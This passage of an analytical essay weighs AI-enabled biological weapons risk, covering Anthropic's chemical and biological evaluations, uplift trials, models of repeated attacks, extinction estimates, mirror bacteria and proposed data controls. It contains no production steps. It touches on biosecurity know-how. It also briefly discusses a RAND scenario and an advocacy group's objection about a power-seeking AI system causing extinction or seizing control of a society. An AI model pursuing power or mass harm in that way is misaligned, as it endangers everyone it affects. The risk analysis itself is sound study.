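For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who probed the models for weaknesses. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but criticizes the evidence, noting that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations and that only three of them gave feedback on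 chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside group to check its conclusion on chemical and biological risk before release.

The risk depends on a model's abilities and on whether its filters work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic reviewed the records and found no clearly concerning misuse. It nevertheless raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from its models in February from "very low" to "low".

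### Which agents the tests measure

Many of the biological tests that companies cite are about viruses. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. Human experts score 22.1%. In February, Anthropic reported 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39.7% for the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Because all its models now score higher than the experts, Anthropic uses the test only to track the trend.

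Anthropic's other evidence on known weapons also leans toward viruses. It includes two longer virology tasks, in which a model works through several stages of a project. The company had set 0.8 as the score that would suggest a need for stronger safeguards, and its best models scored 0.89 on one task and 0.91 on the other. Other tests cover general laboratory skills, such as reading figures and understanding procedures. None of the automated tests specifically covers toxins or bacteria such as anthrax.

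This emphasis on virology fits the priority on pandemics, but a virology score is an imperfect measure of how much a model could help with contagious agents, because some viruses, such as rabies, hardly ever pass from person to person. A low score would also be weak evidence that a model can't help with anthrax or toxins, which involve different skills.

#### Planning trials

Anthropic has also tested whether AI helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In a trial with Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan. One group used only the internet, while another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the plans average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with it. Plans written with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, averaged 42%.

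Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4, just below the 2.8 threshold it had set for stronger safeguards. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. A plan could earn most of the points and still have no chance of success if it got one necessary stage wrong. The trial therefore shows that AI improved the plans considerably, but not that it made a successful attack 2.5 times as likely.

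In an earlier trial by the research organization RAND, small teams spent seven weeks planning a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Experts then judged how viable the plans were, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The study had only about a dozen teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

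The RAND study covered both contagious and non-contagious agents. An interim account from October 2023 described chatbot conversations about plague, which can pass between people, and botulinum toxin, which cannot. The main result combines the scenarios, so it doesn't show whether AI helped more with contagious or non-contagious agents.

#### Laboratory work and tacit knowledge

Scores for plans and answers do not show whether people can do the physical work. Active Site tested this directly in a trial with 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They based the tasks on skills involved in producing viruses, so this trial too is mainly relevant to viral agents. AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. A later analysis that pooled the results suggested that novices with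 AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without it, but the plausible range ran from about 0.7, which would mean that AI hindered them, to 2.6.

The two findings are compatible, because a small benefit on single tasks may not be enough for many novices to complete all of them. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, which is newer than the models in the trial, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. The trial's result for older models therefore can't rule out a larger benefit today.

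Researchers disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people usually learn by doing and find hard to write down. If making a weapon depends heavily on it, a chatbot's written advice will help novices less. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

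"Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" cites as evidence a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. It also tests three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concludes that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. It treats this as a test case for other pathogenic viruses.

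The case of the explosive shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work without formal training. It is weaker evidence about viruses, because chemistry and work with living material can fail in different ways. The conversations with the models are about viruses, but they test whether the instructions are accurate, not whether a novice could follow them. Active Site's trial tested physical work and found no significant benefit from newer models, which suggests that accurate instructions alone did not remove the barrier for most novices. But the trial lasted eight weeks and used ordinary volunteers, so it may understate what a highly motivated person could learn in a year.

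### Misuse that Anthropic has disclosed

There is much less evidence from actual users. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. WDBO, a US radio station, reported that in one case someone asked Claude for help making a virus more harmful.

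Making a virus "more harmful" can affect the scale of an attack in different ways. Making it deadlier raises deaths roughly in proportion if the number of infections stays the same, while making it more contagious could turn an outbreak that would have died out on its own into an epidemic.

The cases also involve a different kind of attacker from the lone individuals in Righetti's model. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, described them to The New York Times as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. States can afford the large-scale production that a mass anthrax attack might require, and most of the agents they considered for warfare in the past were not contagious. The reasons for leaving out non-contagious agents are therefore weaker for states than for a novice working alone.

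## Where the limit on harm holds and where it fails

A non-contagious agent limits the harm from each release, but an attacker may be able to carry out more than one. Danzig (2003), in *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, calls this "reload". He argues that someone who has learned to produce a biological weapon could keep a stock of it and attack one city after another. The September 11, 2001 attacks were harder to repeat because they used up trained pilots who were willing to die, and the hijackers soon lost the advantage of surprise. Passengers on the fourth plane fought back, and the authorities grounded other flights. Danzig therefore advised the US government to plan for a campaign of biological attacks instead of a single one.

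Danzig's later paper, *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (2009), adds that a city's recovery plan depends on supplies from other parts of the country. Cities that expected to be attacked next would keep their own supplies. Deaths would then rise faster than the number of attacks, because later victims would get worse care. Deaths could instead rise more slowly than attacks if people took precautions and doctors recognized the disease sooner.

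A simple model shows how much depends on stopping the attacker. Suppose that the authorities have a probability s of doing so after each attack. The average number of attacks is then

1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s

This is the same sum as for a self-limited outbreak, except that the chance of another attack replaces R. The table shows the result for a small attack and for the lowest modeled toll of a mass anthrax attack.

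| Chance of stopping the attacker after each attack | Average number of attacks | Total deaths at 100 per attack | Total deaths at 130,000 per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 200 | 260,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 13 million |

The bottom right figure is higher than the reported death toll of COVID-19, but hardly realistic, because it requires about 100 very large attacks with no loss of effect. The middle row is more plausible for small attacks, and their total stays low.

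A successful attack could also inspire imitators. Danzig notes that aircraft hijackings and kidnappings of diplomats multiplied after the first dramatic successes. If each attack prompted more than one further attack on average, the number of attacks would grow as an epidemic does, even if the agent were not contagious. So far nothing like this has happened with biological weapons. The 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Danzig thought that most terrorist groups would prefer explosives, which are quicker to prepare and more certain to work.

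### Whether defenses would tighten in time

Righetti responds to the threat of repeated attacks by arguing that societies would strengthen their defenses after the first few. This assumes that the authorities would recognize an attack and then either find the attacker or protect people against the next one.

Past cases give some reason to doubt that an attacker would be identified quickly. In the 1980s a cult in Oregon made about 600 people ill with salmonella, and officials blamed natural causes until a defector told them otherwise more than a year later. The FBI took about seven years to identify the person it held responsible for the anthrax letters, and Danzig thinks its success depended partly on luck. He concludes that the threat of retaliation would do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay unidentified.

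A large anthrax attack would be much harder to mistake for a natural outbreak than a wave of food poisoning would be. Treatment and protective measures can also save lives while the attacker is still free. The assumption is therefore stronger for attacks that kill many people than for small ones, provided governments maintain their defenses. Transformer reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services laid off nearly 25% of its staff in 2025. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, the department says the country "remains fully equipped" for public health threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons from a series of RAND exercises on an AI-enabled virus, lists early warning and biological surveillance among the capabilities the government could still develop.

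AI could weaken the reply in two ways. If it increased the number of capable attackers, arresting one would not stop the others, and only defenses that protect everyone would reduce the total harm. If it enabled a small group to carry out a mass anthrax attack, defenders might have no earlier attacks to learn from. No published trial shows that AI has done this, but Righetti's reason for excluding such attacks could become outdated as models improve.

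### How high the ceiling is for a contagious agent

The size of the human population limits the harm a contagious agent can do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely define a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths, and extinction as the death of everyone. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that existential risk also includes a collapse that kills only part of humanity but from which civilization never recovers.

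In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) consider a hypothetical pandemic that infects 2 billion people, compared with about 770 million reported COVID-19 cases by September 2023. If it killed 10% of those infected, 200 million people would die. They conclude that even this "would likely not threaten human existence".

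Their example is far from the worst case. With R = 2 and no change in behavior, the final-size equation gives 80% of people infected. At the same fatality rate, about 640 million people would die in a world of 8 billion. That is still far short of extinction. In the same model, a pathogen with R = 5 that killed everyone it infected would leave about 56 million people uninfected. More would escape infection if they isolated themselves, though some survivors would die in the collapse that followed.

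Reaching even 200 million deaths would be difficult. Willis and colleagues think that an attack with either kind of agent would probably harm people in the release area, but that a pandemic also requires R, the average number of people each case infects, to stay above 1 as the pathogen changes in its new hosts. They cite an experiment in which a modified bird flu virus spread between ferrets but killed none of them. They think a deliberate pandemic is unlikely to become a greater risk than a natural one within ten years, and they expect most technical obstacles to be overcome within about 30 years. The timing is the weakest part of this forecast, because they based their view of AI's limits on RAND's trial with early chatbots.

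#### RAND's study of extinction

A second RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it using scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons but could not dismiss pathogens.

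Vermeer's main reason for doubt is the number of survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system trying to cause extinction would have to reach them too. It would also have to keep working after the people who maintained its power supply and computers died. The team could not determine whether pathogens present a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility", according to the report's conclusion as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

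The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that this test is too narrow. It says an AI system could take control of a society by killing a small part of it, and could then cause extinction slowly by any means. Its example is the Dutch surrender in 1940, after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million. If the objection is right, it matters less how many people a pathogen could kill directly and whether it is contagious. But the objection concerns an AI system that seeks power, whereas most estimates of AI-enabled biological risk concern people who use AI as a tool.

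#### Estimates of the chance of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge reasons to doubt that a disease could cause human extinction. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat countermeasures, and natural selection may work against the deadliest strains. But they also note that European diseases helped reduce some Native American peoples by 86 to 98%, and that disease has driven a few animal species to extinction, including a rat on Christmas Island. No known disease combines the worst levels of lethality and spread, though each has occurred in separate diseases.

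They then estimate the risk in several rough ways. The table converts their results to yearly odds, spreading the survey's answer evenly over 2008 to 2100.

| Method | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference, with a median of 2% by 2100 for an engineered pandemic | 1 in 4,600 |
| Extrapolation from deaths in terrorist attacks | 1 in 700,000 |
| Extrapolation from deaths in wars | 1 in 2 million |
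| Accidents and misuse in research on potential pandemic pathogens | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.25 million |

The highest estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest, and each has a serious weakness. The survey respondents had no training in forecasting for the task. The research estimate assumes that 1 in 10,000 pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary".

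The extrapolation from terrorism has a problem that bears directly on contagion. It uses a power law, under which the chance that an attack kills more than x people falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed power. For biological and chemical terrorism that power is about −0.5, so the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people would be

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that 5 billion deaths would lead to extinction. But agents that do not spread between people caused almost all the deaths in the record, and no point-source attack could kill 5 billion people. The calculation therefore extends a pattern from non-contagious agents far beyond the number of deaths those agents can cause.

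The case for prioritizing pandemics does not depend on any of these extinction estimates. An outbreak that killed 200 million people would leave almost 98% of humanity alive, but its death toll would still be about 67 times the highest modeled for a mass anthrax attack.

### When an agent multiplies outside people

An agent can exceed the limit on harm set by its release even without spreading from person to person. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) describes three extreme threats. In the "fast" scenario, a lethal disease spreads rapidly between people, and in the "silent" scenario, it infects much of the population before anyone shows symptoms. In the "saturating" scenario, a pathogen replicates and persists in the environment. The number of victims could then keep rising even if R between people were zero, because people could catch the pathogen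 from their surroundings.

Persistence alone does not remove the limit on harm. Danzig warns that leftover anthrax could go on killing people in Manhattan for decades after an attack. This would lengthen exposure and make cleanup very expensive, but the danger would still come from what the attacker released. An agent that multiplies in the environment adds to that amount without further effort by the attacker.

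Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses, are a hard case for the distinction between contagious and non-contagious agents. Adamala and colleagues warned in 2024 that they could grow and spread through the environment because natural defenses might fail to control them. A classification based only on whether an agent passes from person to person could group them with ricin. The limit on harm fails when an agent can replicate itself beyond the attacker's control, and contagion between people is the most familiar form of such replication.

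Environmental spread would also weaken the argument about isolated survivors. A remote community can turn away visitors, but it can't easily avoid soil, water or air in which a pathogen is multiplying. Accordingly, Patel and colleagues propose respirators and cleaner indoor air for the fast scenario, but sealed shelters with filtered air and fully enclosed suits for the saturating one. They deliberately chose scenarios close to the worst case and do not estimate how likely such a pathogen is.

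Foot-and-mouth disease spreads very easily among livestock but poses little danger to people. Danzig expects a US outbreak to cost more than $10 billion. A death count would miss nearly all of this harm. The cost would exceed the economic threshold in California's SB 53 but not the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Which threats to put first

Some researchers doubt that AI-enabled biological risk deserves so much attention. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the available studies and found no good evidence of an immediate risk. Of four chatbot studies, one reported a potential benefit to attackers but did not compare chatbots with ordinary internet access. Two others did and found no statistically significant benefit. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to show whether it was significant. Peppin and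 colleagues also thought specialized biological tools were still too unreliable to be very dangerous.

Models have improved greatly since then, though Active Site's trial again found no significant benefit for novices in the laboratory. Such findings are less reassuring about contagious agents. In Righetti's model, an increase of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance that someone releases a virus would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. No trial with 50 or 150 participants could detect a change that small in the chance of an attack. This supports caution about pandemics even when trials find no significant benefit.

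But the same reasoning could justify alarm about almost any technology if someone assumed a large enough death toll. Peppin and colleagues ask researchers to analyze the whole chain from intention to attack and show where AI makes a difference. This request is reasonable however large the possible harm, because a high death toll does not show that AI makes the attack more likely.

#### Other attackers and other targets

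Most biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. According to the article, an attacker could also target crops, causing food shortages or economic damage. A focus on novices and human pandemics would miss both concerns.

States are the most capable of the skilled actors. Axios quotes a US intelligence assessment that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons program. The harm from such a release depends heavily on whether the agent is contagious. An accident like the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak harms only the people exposed to the leaked material, but a leaked virus with R above 1 could start a pandemic.

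#### Viruses designed with AI

In August 2026, Stanford researchers published work in which they used AI to design new viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli* and might have medical uses. According to Axios, designing a virus that infects people would be many steps harder, and the work still requires a lot of manual labor. The result shows that AI can help design a working virus, but it is no evidence that AI can design one with R above 1 among humans.

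Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, says in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, partly because many more designs now work. The success rate for proteins designed to bind to a chosen target rose from about 1 in 1,000 in 2022 to about half in 2025, so a small team can make progress at low cost. But he does not think that AI can invent entirely new viruses, or that attackers could make one without access to essential supplies. He thinks the best defense is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

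Kaelber also doubts that slowing down the leading AI models or strengthening their safeguards would work as well against biological threats as it might against cyberattacks. Transformer reports that most biological design tools are open source, so their developers can't withdraw them once people have copied them. Peppin and colleagues also want more attention to models built for biology. So the skeptics and those who fear engineered pandemics agree that chatbots are only part of the problem.

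#### Priorities and their gaps

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes data controls that prioritize pandemic risks. It sorts new biological data into five levels according to how much the data could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The highest level covers traits of viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics, and a lower one covers viruses that could cause pandemics in animals. Most biological data would remain unrestricted, which keeps the burden on research low. Two biological models performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training, which is some evidence that such controls could work.

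The proposal's priority on pandemics also leaves gaps. All four restricted levels cover only viruses, so data about toxins and bacteria would be unrestricted. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves quote a broader definition of severe biological risk that includes "pandemic-like events in animals, plants or the environment". Mirror bacteria could fit that definition, but data about them would still be unrestricted. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary, so later versions could close this gap.

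Danzig proposed four cases for the US government to plan for, rather than a ranking: attacks with anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and foot-and-mouth disease. Of these, only smallpox spreads readily between people. He argued that preparing for these four would cover most other likely attacks. Plague, for example, is contagious like smallpox and bacterial like anthrax, so plans for those two would cover most of what a response to plague would require.
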